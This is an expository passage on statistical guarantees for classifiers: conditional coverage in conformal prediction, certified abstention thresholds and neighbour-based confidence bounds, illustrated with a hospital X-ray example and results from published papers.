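Conditional coverage is possible if one of the conditions does not apply. If a classifier uses only sex and age band, for example, many patients share the same input, so the hospital can calibrate on patients with identical values. If a numerical outcome follows a linear model with normally distributed noise, the textbook prediction interval has exact conditional coverage. But films do not repeat exactly, and nobody has a comparably simple model of how they relate to diagnoses.

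### Covering every large group

A hospital might settle for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that the hospital can get this by aiming for 99% coverage overall. At most 1% of patients then get a set without the true label. Even if they all belong to the same tenth of the patients, 90% of that group are still covered. For groups as small as 1% of patients, the overall target has to be 99.9%.

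However, the sets become much larger. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, essentially no method can do better than this simple approach if it has to work for every distribution and the inputs never repeat. The requirement is so demanding because it applies to every conceivable group, even one whose members have nothing in common.

### Calibrating each group separately

The hospital can avoid this problem by choosing a few groups in advance. It divides its calibration films by group, computes a threshold for each group, and uses the threshold for a new film's group. The rank argument from the previous section then holds within every group, so each group has at least 90% coverage.

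The groups can also be the labels themselves. Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails, with a target coverage of 95%. With a single threshold, the sets missed the true label for 3.64% of ordinary emails and 9.06% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each class, the miss rates were 5.10% and 5.15%. The share of sets that contained both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

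In a hospital, calibrating by label guarantees that at least 90% of patients with pneumonia get a set that includes "pneumonia", which helps limit missed diagnoses. But it does not give the doctor a probability for her patient, because she does not yet know whether the patient has pneumonia. She does know the patient's age and which machine took the X-ray, so she can use a guarantee for groups defined by age or machine.

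Every additional group leaves fewer calibration films for the others. The table shows what happens when a hospital divides 1,000 independent films equally among its groups and targets 90% coverage. As in the previous section, each group's coverage depends on which calibration films the hospital happened to draw.

| Groups | Films per group | Chance that a given group's coverage is below 85% | Expected number of such groups |
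|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Under 0.001% | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.5% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 18% | 8.8 |

Dividing the films by two sexes, five age bands and two types of machine gives 20 groups. Adding five yes-or-no attributes would give 640 groups, with fewer than two films each on average. The method needs at least nine films in a group before it can leave out any label.

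Vovk recommends at least about 100 examples per group. If portable films make up 2% of the total, as in the first section, the hospital needs about 5,000 labelled films to get 100 portable ones, unless it collects extra portable films.

### Overlapping groups

Groups can also overlap. A 75-year-old woman with a portable film belongs to the groups "women", "over 70" and "portable". Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each of these groups, with a small correction, and use the highest one for her. This guarantees the target coverage in every listed group above a chosen minimum size. The hospital does not have to divide its films into small cells, but coverage among people in all three groups may still be too low.

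If the list is too rich, the guarantee becomes useless again. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, here of the list of groups rather than of a hypothesis class. If the groups are all the balls in the space of inputs, each containing the patients within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of features. For numerical predictions from *n* labelled examples, they prove that if the VC dimension is 2*n* + 2 or more and the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, no method can improve on simply raising the overall target. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so about 1,500 labelled images would not be enough to guarantee coverage in every ball.

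They also prove that their method gives nearly the best intervals of its kind if the VC dimension is well below δ*n*/(ln *n*)², where δ is the minimum group size and *n* is now the number of calibration examples. With groups of at least 10%, this expression is about 2 for 1,000 examples and about 75 for 100,000. These numbers are only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify a constant factor.

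### Weighting the population

Conditional coverage can also be described using weighted averages. Suppose each case scores 1 if its set contains the true label and 0 if not, minus the target of 0.9. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, note that conditional coverage is exactly 90% if the weighted average of these scores is zero for every way of weighting the inputs.

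Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) developed a method that requires this only for a family of weightings chosen by the user. The method replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the input, fitted to the calibration scores by quantile regression (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, 2026). The guarantee holds for finite samples. A weighting that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group, while one that increases with age gives coverage for an older population.

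This would help the second hospital in the previous section, where coverage fell to 58% because half the films were hard. If the family includes separate weights for easy and hard films, coverage is 90% for both kinds and therefore at both hospitals. However, this does not protect the second hospital against differences left out of the family.

### Calibrating on similar inputs

Another approach gives more weight to calibration films that resemble the new one. Guan (2023) developed a version called localized conformal prediction. Proving that coverage at the new film approaches the target requires assuming that similar films have similar distributions of scores. That assumption rules out the second population in Vovk's proof, where the labels change abruptly in a tiny region.

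A rough calculation shows how much data this takes. Suppose there are *n* calibration films, each with *d* features, and the method uses only those within a distance *h* of the new film. The error from treating these films as equivalent to the new one is proportional to *h*. Their number is proportional to *nh^d*, so the sampling error is proportional to 1/√(*nh^d*). Increasing *h* raises the first error and lowers the second. The two balance when *h* is proportional to *n*^(−1/(*d* + 2)), and the total error shrinks at that rate. Halving the error therefore takes 2³ = 8 times as many films with one feature, and 2²², or about four million, times as many with 20 features.

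Local weighting can also lose the guarantee of average coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, tested a locally weighted method with a 95% coverage target. Its average coverage on CIFAR-10 was 93.0%, compared with 94.7% for the standard method. Hore and Barber (2025) restored the average guarantee by centring the weights on a randomly chosen point near the new input. Their method also guarantees coverage conditional on this random point, but not conditional on the input itself.

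### Scores that adapt to the input

More data alone may not make coverage equal across inputs. Zhou and colleagues study prediction intervals of equal width for numerical outcomes. They prove that, under mild conditions, coverage at each input settles at a fixed value as the dataset grows. This value can be far from the target if the model has the wrong form or some inputs have noisier outcomes than others.

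Aiming for small sets can make coverage less uniform across inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues show that every method with guaranteed average coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction. They also show that scoring each label by 1 divided by its true probability given the input produces the smallest sets on average.

Suppose that 90% of films are easy, with one label that is correct with probability 99%, and the other 10% are hard, with five equally likely labels. A method that reaches 90% coverage with the fewest labels on average gives every easy film its likely label, which covers 89.1% of all films. To cover the remaining 0.9%, it can give a single label to 45% of the hard films and leave the rest with empty sets. The average set then has fewer than one label, but coverage on hard films is only 9%. To cover at least 90% of them without random choices, the method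 would have to return all five labels for each.

*Knowing what You Know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2021) trains a second model to predict how low the true label's score might fall for each input. It then shifts this predicted level by a constant computed from the calibration set and includes all labels that score above the shifted level. The shift guarantees average coverage even if the second model is poor. Conditional coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data, and only if both models converge to the right values.

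The adaptive prediction sets in the previous section are also meant to be larger for hard inputs. Neither method guarantees conditional coverage for a finite dataset, so a hospital has to measure the coverage it gets.

### Measuring uneven coverage

We cannot observe the coverage for a single film, because each film has only one true label and will not appear again. The usual solution is to group test films and compare each group's coverage with the target, but the result depends heavily on the choice of groups.

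Braun and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict when a prediction set will miss the true label. They call the resulting measure the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. It works as follows:

1. Compute prediction sets for labelled test examples, and record whether each set contains the true label.
2. Train a classifier to predict this from the input alone. Cross-validation ensures that the classifier never scores an example on which it was trained.
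3. Compare its predictions with a constant prediction of 90%, using a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

If a classifier beats the constant prediction on average, coverage must vary with the input in a predictable way, so conditional coverage cannot be exactly 90% for every input.

The recommended version of ERT estimates the average distance between the coverage at each input and the target. It only requires the second classifier to tell whether coverage at an input is above or below 90%. At the first of the two hospitals, coverage is 8 points too high on the easy 90% of films and 72 points too low on the hard 10%. A perfect second classifier would give an ERT of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 72 = 14.4 points, even though average coverage is exactly 90%. A classifier that could not tell easy films from hard ones would give a value near zero. Apart from sampling error, ERT is therefore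 a lower bound on the true deviation. A clearly positive value shows that coverage is uneven, but coverage may also be uneven when the value is near zero.

Braun and colleagues tested ERT on artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected the outcome. They compared standard conformal sets, whose coverage deviated from 90% by 9.8 points on average, with ideal sets that had 90% coverage for every input. The table gives the results for 1,500 test examples.

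| Measure | Standard sets | Ideal sets |
|---|---|---|
| ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average gap between coverage in clusters of inputs and the target | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage in any of many slices through the data | 74% | 79% |

The clusters hardly distinguished the two cases, because they mixed inputs with high and low coverage. The slices wrongly indicated poor coverage for the ideal sets, because the measure reports only the lowest coverage among many slices, and some have low coverage by chance.

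The choice of the second classifier also matters. Braun and colleagues compared classifiers on eight real datasets, scoring each by the share it detected of the largest deviation any classifier found. Averaged over test sets of different sizes, the best classifier detected 72.7%, and a method based on clusters detected 33.7%. They recommend LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. It detected 68.9% and took about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 examples on an ordinary processor.

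They then used ERT to compare conformal methods on 12 datasets with numerical outcomes and a target of 90%. Methods designed for conditional coverage had the smallest deviations, but their sets were often larger. On the bank8FM dataset, intervals of constant width had a deviation of 9.8 points. Scaling the width by the predicted noise at each input reduced this to 1.4 points but made the intervals about 12% larger. On the miami dataset, the same change reduced the deviation from 8.4 to 3.3 points and made the intervals smaller.

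The results for image classifiers were less encouraging. The adaptive score from the previous section had a higher ERT than the simple softmax score on all four datasets (7.2 points against 1.6 on CIFAR-10, for example). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the simple score had the higher value under another version of ERT that penalises extreme failures more heavily. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the simple score producing more empty sets, which never contain the true label. They conclude that both scores remain far from conditional coverage.

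Zhou and colleagues developed a similar method that also trains a second classifier to predict coverage. They report separately how far coverage falls below the target and how far it exceeds it, because a doctor is likely to worry more about sets that miss the diagnosis than about sets that are too large.

The hospital could also leave the prediction set unchanged and use the second classifier to warn the doctor that sets for films like this one contain the true label about 60% of the time. This is more informative than the 90% average, but it is another model's estimate and has no guarantee.

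### How far coverage can fall

Average coverage does limit how many inputs can have poor coverage. In November 2026, Colombo published bounds of this kind that hold for any distribution. The simplest states that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, then for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, the coverage is at least

1 − α/δ.

With a target of 90%, α is 0.1. For δ = 0.5, at least half of all inputs have coverage of 80% or more. For δ = 0.2, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. If more than 20% of inputs had coverage below 50%, those inputs alone would produce misses in more than 10% of all cases.

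At δ = 0.1, the bound is zero, so up to a tenth of inputs may have no coverage. The result does not contradict Vovk's theorem because it limits the number of badly covered inputs but does not guarantee anything for a particular one.

These figures are averages over possible calibration sets. For a hospital that calibrates once, Colombo's version of the bound is weaker. With 1,000 calibration films, the 50% in the example falls to 25% if the hospital allows average coverage to be 5 points below the target. This holds with about 79% probability over the calibration set and the new patient together.

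Colombo also derives a bound from the variance of coverage across inputs:

1 − α − √(variance × (1 − δ)/δ).

If the variance is unknown, one has to use its largest possible value, α(1 − α), and the resulting bound is never better than the simpler one when the simpler one is above zero. But if the standard deviation of coverage across inputs is 5 percentage points (a variance of 0.0025), then with a 90% target and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 75% or more.

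It is hard to establish that the variance of coverage across inputs is small. Colombo estimates the coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours in a labelled dataset, and acknowledges that no finite dataset can guarantee the accuracy of this estimate without further assumptions. The estimate also uses few neighbours, about eight for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Even if coverage were exactly 95% at every input, averages over eight neighbours would have a variance of about 0.05 × 0.95/8 ≈ 0.006 by chance. The estimated variance on CIFAR-10 was 0.007 or 0.008 for all four methods compared, so most of it could be noise. This noise tends to make the bound too cautious, and it also makes it hard to tell which method has the most even coverage.

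## Can a classifier be made to withhold the answers it would get wrong?

Conformal prediction returns extra labels when a film is hard to classify. A hospital may prefer selective prediction, in which the classifier gives one label for most films and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The classifier computes a score for each film, such as the softmax score of its top label. It gives that label if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. The two measures of its performance are the share of films it answers and its selective error, which is the error rate among those answers.

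In 1970, Chao Chow worked out the best rule for when a classifier should withhold an answer, assuming every probability is known. If a wrong label is 100 times as bad as a referral to a radiologist, the classifier should answer only when the probability of an error is below 1%. Nobody knows these probabilities for X-ray films, so a classifier has to use a score instead. As in conformal prediction, only the ranking of the scores matters, and wrong answers should mostly rank below right ones.

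Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on a network that mislabelled about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 images. With a confidence threshold chosen to keep the error rate on answered images below 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. These figures imply that it withheld almost 90% of its wrong answers, but also that nearly three quarters of the answers it withheld were correct.

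The error rate on the images a network answers also depends on the score used to select them. On ImageNet, when the network answered 60% of the images, this error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with a score based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

### Certifying a threshold

To guarantee a selective error of at most 1%, the hospital needs labelled films that played no part in training the classifier. For a single threshold, the procedure is:

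1. Fix the classifier, the score and the threshold.
2. Run the classifier on the labelled films. Count the answers it issues, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*. Ignore the films on which it abstains.
3. Calculate the probability of *e* or fewer errors in *n* answers if the true selective error were exactly 1%.
4. Certify the threshold if this probability is at most 5%.

This is a one-sided version of the binomial interval from the first section. If the true selective error is above 1%, the hospital has at most a 5% chance of drawing films that lead it to certify the threshold anyway.

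With no errors, the probability in step 3 is 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. With one error the hospital needs 473 issued answers, and with two it needs 628. If the classifier answers only 60% of films, the hospital has to label about 500 films to get 299 answers.

The hospital usually wants to try several thresholds and use the one that lets the classifier answer on the most films. If it tests 20 thresholds at the 5% level, a bad one may pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each threshold has to pass at 0.25%. This takes 597 error-free answers instead of 299.

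Other ways to choose a threshold require less correction for multiple tests. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which needs only 13 tests for 5,000 images, so they divide the allowed probability of failure by 13. However, their proof treats the tested thresholds as fixed, although the result of each test determines the next threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid this problem by fixing the order in advance. They start with the strictest threshold, test each one at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes choosing a threshold on one labelled set and testing only that threshold on a second set.

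None of these procedures guarantees that the classifier will give an answer for many films. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore bounds both the share of cases answered and the selective error.

A certificate for all films also doesn't guarantee the error rate within any particular group. To certify portable films separately, the hospital needs 299 error-free answers on portable films. Only 2% of films are portable, so it would have to label about 15,000 randomly chosen films, even if the classifier answered every portable one. For 20 groups it needs 5,980 error-free answers, or 11,940 if the risk that any of the 20 certificates is wrong must be at most 5%.

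### When the data cannot return a certificate

A classifier can meet the target and still fail the test. Suppose its true selective error is 0.5%, half the permitted rate. The chance of no errors in 299 answers is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so the hospital will probably see an error and have to withhold the certificate. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of issued answers, for a target of 1% and 95% confidence.

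| Issued answers | Errors allowed | Chance of a certificate if the true selective error is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 4 | Over 99% | 44% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | 92% | 10% |

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call this chance the availability of a certificate. Their paper, from September 2026, treats the validity of certificates as settled and asks how often limited data can produce one. For a permitted error of 10%, a true error of 5% and 95% confidence in all the certificates together, they calculate how many issued answers each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate:

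| Groups | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 |
| 50 | 450 |
| 500 | 600 |

The number of answers needed per group grows slowly, but the total for 50 groups is already 22,500. The margin between the true error and the permitted error has a much larger effect. If the true error is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 answers, or about 670,000 in total. The margin is five times smaller, so detecting it takes at least 25 times as much data, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

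Priye and colleagues tested four systems: a language model (Qwen2.5-14B) that chose which software function to call, a filter that blocked toxic comments, a classifier of skin lesions and a film recommender. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of cases answered with one certificate for the whole system, and the second is the share answered with a separate certificate for every group. Both figures are averages over ten random splits of the data, and a split with no certificate counts as zero.

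| System | Cases | Groups | Accuracy without abstaining | At most 30% error | At most 20% error | At most 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 753 | 4 | 83% | 100% / 84% | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Comment filter | 8,000 | 5 | 89% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Skin lesions | 1,003 | 7 | 86% | 100% / 81% | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Film recommender | 8,000 | 18 | 76% | 100% / 86% | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

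The lesion classifier is right on 86% of images, so it can answer all of them when a 20% error rate is allowed. At 10%, it answers about half. Separate certificates for its seven predicted classes reduce the share answered only slightly, but for the recommender's 18 genres they reduce it from 32% to 4%. Separate certificates can also increase the share answered, because each group gets its own threshold. With two groups and a 20% error rate allowed, the recommender answers 79% of cases, compared with 65% for a single certificate. These results come from one trained model per task. The comment filter's answer counts as correct if the comment is toxic, even if the filter names the wrong kind of toxicity.

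A developer can merge small groups so that they share a certificate. In simulations where the true error rates were known, the best merging let the classifier answer 15.7 percentage points more of the cases than merging into groups of similar size. When the rates were estimated from limited data, the gain fell to 0.5 points. It rose to 6.0 points when Priye and colleagues used one part of the data to draw up candidate groupings and another to choose among them. But random groupings were only 2.1 points worse on average, and no worse in the median case.

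They also tested merging on classifiers that sort users' requests by intent. A grouping chosen on separate data beat groups of similar size in 59 of 60 comparisons. In one dataset, the requests came from 18 scenarios. Forbidding merges across scenarios reduced the share answered by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six scenarios then had any certified answers. A grouping chosen only to get certificates may therefore combine cases that users need to keep apart.

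All these certificates assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. When Priye and colleagues raised the share of requests that fitted none of the known intents to 30%, the accuracy of the issued answers, certified at 90%, fell to 75%. Reweighting the data with the exact new proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers instead turned some confident right answers into wrong ones, the inputs looked the same as before, so no reweighting based on inputs could help.

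### Bounds for scores and single labels

A certified threshold gives every issued answer the same error bound. In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) give a separate bound for each range of scores. They divided the softmax scores of an ImageNet classifier into 20 bins and used 20,000 labelled images to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the accuracy in each bin. They limited each interval's chance of being wrong to 0.05%, a twentieth of the permitted 1%, so all 20 are correct with a probability of at least 99%. A user can therefore choose a threshold after seeing the intervals without a further correction. But a photograph's interval is for the average accuracy across its bin, which may include both easy and hard photographs.

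Conformal prediction can also serve as a selective rule if the classifier answers only when the set contains one label. As the section on conformal sets showed, 20% of these single labels can be wrong even with 90% coverage. In *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023) use the same arithmetic to derive a guarantee for two-label problems. They define a prediction's confidence as the highest coverage target at which its set still has only one label. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 new films and the classifier answers only those with a confidence of at least 99%. An answer can be wrong only if the 99% set left out the true label, which happens for about ten of the 1,000 films on average. If 400 films qualify, the expected selective error is at most about 10/400, or 2.5%. The hospital needs the whole batch to calculate this, so the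 method does not work for patients who arrive one at a time.

*Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (Schmaltz and Rasooly, 2022) proposes a rule that works for a single new case. The rule compares the case with calibration examples that have the same predicted label and a similar relation to their nearest training examples. It calculates the share of correct predictions twice, once counting the new prediction as right and once as wrong. If 45 of 49 similar examples are correct, the two shares are 46/50 and 45/50. The rule issues the answer only if the lower share is at least 90%, the accuracy the method is meant to guarantee among issued answers. The guarantee requires that, within each group of similar cases, the data be sampled independently from one distribution.

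One test of the new rule was predicting the local shape of a protein at each of its amino acids. On one test set, a standard conformal method with 90% coverage gave a single label to 36% of the amino acids, and 86% of these labels were right. The new rule labeled only 16% of the amino acids, but 93% of its labels were right. A harder task was finding grammatical errors in text unlike the training data. When the conformal method gave a single label to a word that was actually an error, the label was right only 34% of the time. The new rule raised this to 92%, but it labeled only 5% of all words.

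### Refusing when the record gets worse

*SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues) drops the assumption about the distribution. Its method takes cases one at a time and receives the true label after each, even if it withheld the answer. It issues the classifier's answer with a probability that depends on the classifier's record so far.

The method treats this choice as a contest between the classifier and a dummy that always refuses. Each starts with a weight of one half. After every case, the method multiplies the classifier's weight by e^(−η) if the classifier was wrong, and the dummy's weight by e^(−ηε) in any case. Here ε is the permitted error rate and η sets how fast the weights change. After *t* cases,

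classifier's weight / dummy's weight = exp(η × (ε*t* − errors so far)).

The method answers with a probability equal to the classifier's share of the total weight. With ε = 5%, the classifier is allowed five errors in 100 cases. If η is 0.5 and it has made only one, the ratio of its weight to the remaining weight is e², and the method answers the next case with a probability of 88%. If it has made 11, the ratio is e^(−3) and the probability is about 5%.

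Kocak and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers grows, the error rate among issued answers has a limit of at most ε for any data, even if an opponent chooses the cases without seeing the random choices. This error rate is the expected number of wrong answers divided by the expected number of answers. With the best value of η, it exceeds ε by at most about 1.6 percentage points after 10,000 answers. The best η is unknown in advance, and the bound on this excess is about 3.4 times as large for their practical version. If the classifier's long-run error rate is below ε, the method refuses only a finite number of times.

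The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, film reviews and news articles, using 10,000 cases in each test and a permitted error of 5%. They scrambled the meaning of the labels after every 2,000 cases. A threshold on the classifier's confidence did not keep the error below 5% after these changes. SafePredict kept the error within the limit on the digits and reviews. On the news articles, the classifier never became accurate enough, and SafePredict answered only about 16 of the 10,000 cases. Its error rate on those answers was far above 5%, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns the long run.

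SafePredict on its own decides whether to answer without using any information about the new case, so two patients at the same point in the stream would have the same probability of getting an answer, however clear or blurred their films were. Kocak and colleagues therefore also combine it with a confidence threshold, which withholds doubtful answers while SafePredict monitors the error rate of the rest. SafePredict also needs a true label for every case, which a hospital may get months later or never.

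| Design | What it bounds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold | Error rate among all issued answers | Independent cases from one distribution |
| Park and colleagues | Accuracy among answers with similar scores | The same |
| Johansson and colleagues | Expected errors among the answers issued for a batch | Exchangeability |
| Schmaltz and Rasooly | Average error among issued answers | Independent cases from one distribution within each group of similar cases |
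| SafePredict | Long-run error rate among issued answers | Nothing about the distribution, but a true label after every case |

### A bad group inside a certified pool

None of these designs certifies that a particular answer is right, or even that it is as reliable as the others. Suppose the hospital applies a threshold to its classifier from the first section, which makes most of its errors on portable films:

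| Films | Answers without abstaining | Errors | Answers above the threshold | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 200 | 80 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Other | 9,800 | 20 (0.2%) | 9,000 | 2 (0.02%) |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 9,100 | 62 (0.7%) |

The selective error is lower than the original error, and 62 errors in 9,100 answers are few enough to certify a rate of at most 1%. But a label issued for a portable film is more likely to be wrong than before. This happens if the classifier relies on a misleading shortcut in portable films that gives its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones.

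*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a classifier abstain can widen the accuracy gap between groups while improving average accuracy. Abstention worked better for models that were already equally accurate on every group.

If the hospital certified portable films separately, the threshold would fail for them and the classifier would abstain on them. But separate certification protects only the groups that someone has listed.

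### When a bounded error rate is enough

A defender of selective prediction can reply that many decisions don't require certainty about each case. A hospital that expects to issue 10,000 labels a year with a selective error of at most 1% can expect at most 100 wrong ones. Even without knowing which labels are wrong, it can decide whether to use the system by comparing this number with the number of errors its radiologists would make on the same films.

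Park and colleagues give an example where only the total error rate matters. They combined a fast image classifier with a slow one that had an error rate of 22.3%, and ran the slow one only when the fast one was not confident enough. They used binomial bounds to choose a confidence threshold that would add at most 2 percentage points to the error rate. The combination had an error rate of 23.3% and needed 32% less computation. Using the observed frequencies without the bounds gave an error rate of 24.5%, above the 24.3% limit.

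The reply is right about whether to adopt a system, provided that the distribution stays the same and it doesn't matter who bears the errors. It is weaker for the decision about a single film, even if the hospital cares only about total cost. Under Chow's costs, each error counts as much as 100 referrals. Since 60% of the labels on portable films are wrong, relying on one has an expected cost of 60 referrals, compared with one for sending the film to a radiologist. The certified average error of 1% still allows the hospital to issue the label, but a doctor who can see that the film is portable should not rely on it.

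## Does closeness to known examples show that a prediction is right?

A doctor who doubts the classifier's label for a chest X-ray can look up the most similar X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. If nearly all of them show pneumonia, she has evidence about X-rays like this one, which an average error rate does not give her. This evidence is weaker if the chance of pneumonia can change sharply between similar X-rays.

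### A bound from the neighbours

Suppose a hospital records a few measurements for each patient, and the chance that a patient is ill changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between patients' measurements. *L* is a Lipschitz constant, like the *K* in the section on robustness certificates, but it describes the population rather than the classifier, which developers can inspect. Suppose also that *k* past patients have measurements within a distance *r* of a new patient's.

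1. Each neighbour's chance of being ill differs from the new patient's by at most *L* × *r*, so the neighbours' average chance does too.
2. The share of neighbours who turned out to be ill may differ from their average chance by luck. If their diagnoses are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits this difference to √(ln(2/δ)/(2*k*)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

With the same probability, therefore,

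chance that the new patient is ill ≥ share of neighbours who are ill − *L* × *r* − √(ln(2/δ)/(2*k*)).

If *L* = 0.5, *r* = 0.1 and 194 of the 200 neighbours (97%) are ill, the second term is 0.05. For 95% confidence, the third term is √(ln 40/400), or about 0.096. The new patient's chance of being ill is then at least 0.97 − 0.05 − 0.096, or about 0.82.

This bound is for a patient with exactly her measurements, and the 95% is a probability over her neighbours' diagnoses. As the section on conditional coverage showed, a useful guarantee for every input needs an assumption, which here is the limit *L*. The bound doesn't prove that she is ill, and it covers only one patient at a time. If the hospital wants 100 such bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, her bound falls from 0.82 to about 0.78.

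A larger radius brings in more neighbours, but they tell us less about the new patient. With two evenly spread measurements, doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbours. If 97% of them are ill at every radius, the bound changes as follows:

| Radius | Neighbours | Allowance for distance | Allowance for luck | Chance of illness is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.025 | 0.192 | 0.75 |
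| 0.1 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 3,200 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.75 |

The hospital has to choose the radius before looking at the diagnoses. If it tries several radii and reports the best result, it must correct for multiple testing.

When the measurements fully determine the diagnosis, the chance of illness is always 0 or 1. If that chance can change by at most *L* per unit of distance, it must be the same for any two patients less than 1/*L* apart, so one correctly diagnosed neighbour within that distance is enough to establish the label. But under the blood test's cutoff rule, the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, so no value of *L* is large enough unless there is a gap around the cutoff where no patient's value ever falls.

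### Confidence scores with proofs

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues built an algorithm on the same idea. They require that a confidence score never exceed the chance that a label is right, and that it not be uselessly low for most inputs. The algorithm divides the input space into cubes and finds the share of training examples in the new input's cube that are positive. It then subtracts allowances for sampling error and for how much the chance of a positive label can vary within the cube.

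*Identifying Regions of Trusted Predictions*, a fuller version by Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, gives an interval for the chance of a positive label at each input. Both papers take the greatest distance within the cube to be √2 times its side, which is correct for two features, but for *d* features the factor should be √*d*.

They prove that the intervals become narrow for most inputs as the training set grows, but their allowance for sampling error is large because it has to cover uncertainty about both how many inputs fall in the cube and what their labels are. With 10,000 training examples, 200 of them in the cube, and 95% confidence, the allowance is larger than 1, so the interval is uninformative. An allowance of 0.096 would require about 3,200 of the examples to be in the cube. The calculation in the previous part needs only 200 for the same allowance because it takes the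 number of neighbours as given.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption, that some rule in the hospital's hypothesis class has a low error rate, is never enough. The best rule may be wrong about everyone in a small group, and the new patient may belong to that group. So a score that never overstates the chance of being right at any input must be uninformative for some of the possible distributions.

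A low overall error rate limits the error rate within a large region of inputs. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 1% of all inputs. Suppose also that the rules that fit the data almost as well disagree with one another on some inputs in the region, and that these make up at most 0.5% of all inputs. Within the region, the learned rule can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree, which is at most 1.5% of all inputs. If the region contains 20% of inputs, the error rate there is at most 1.5/20, or 7.5%, before an allowance for sampling error. If the region contains only 1% of inputs, the bound is 150%, so it is uninformative.

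### Many features and an unknown *L*

With two features spread evenly over a unit square, about 3% of examples lie within 0.1 of a typical input, so a hospital needs about 6,400 examples to find 200 neighbours within that distance. With 20 features spread evenly over a unit cube, it would need about 10²⁴ examples.

A larger radius doesn't solve this problem. The convergence proof of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues uses cubes with side *m*^(−1/(8*d*)), where *m* is the number of training examples and *d* is the number of features. For a million examples and 20 features, the side is about 0.92, so each cube spans almost the whole range of every feature. Two points in it can be 4.1 apart, and with *L* = 0.5 the allowance for distance is about 2. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, the bound is useless. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dimension of the region where the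 data lie can replace the number of features, which helps when the features are closely related.

*L* is also unknown. If it is 2 rather than 0.5, the bound in the first example falls from 0.82 to 0.67, and if it is 5, to 0.37. Data can show that a proposed *L* is too small, for instance when two neighbouring groups of patients have very different rates of illness, but not that it is large enough, because the chance of illness might rise and fall between the observed patients.

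If the distance between images is measured in pixels, *L* would have to be large, because a small nodule changes few pixels in an X-ray but may mean cancer. Shifting the X-ray slightly to one side changes many pixels without changing the diagnosis.

### Measuring distance inside a network

Each layer of a neural network turns the film into a new list of numbers. Training tends to bring films with the same label closer together in the later layers, so distances between films there may be more relevant to the diagnosis than distances between their pixel values.

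Jiang, Kim and colleagues introduced the trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). The method first discards outlying training examples from each class. It then divides the new example's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. For an X-ray film labeled "pneumonia", if the nearest remaining pneumonia film is at a distance of 2 and the nearest remaining film of any other class is at 5, the trust score is 2.5.

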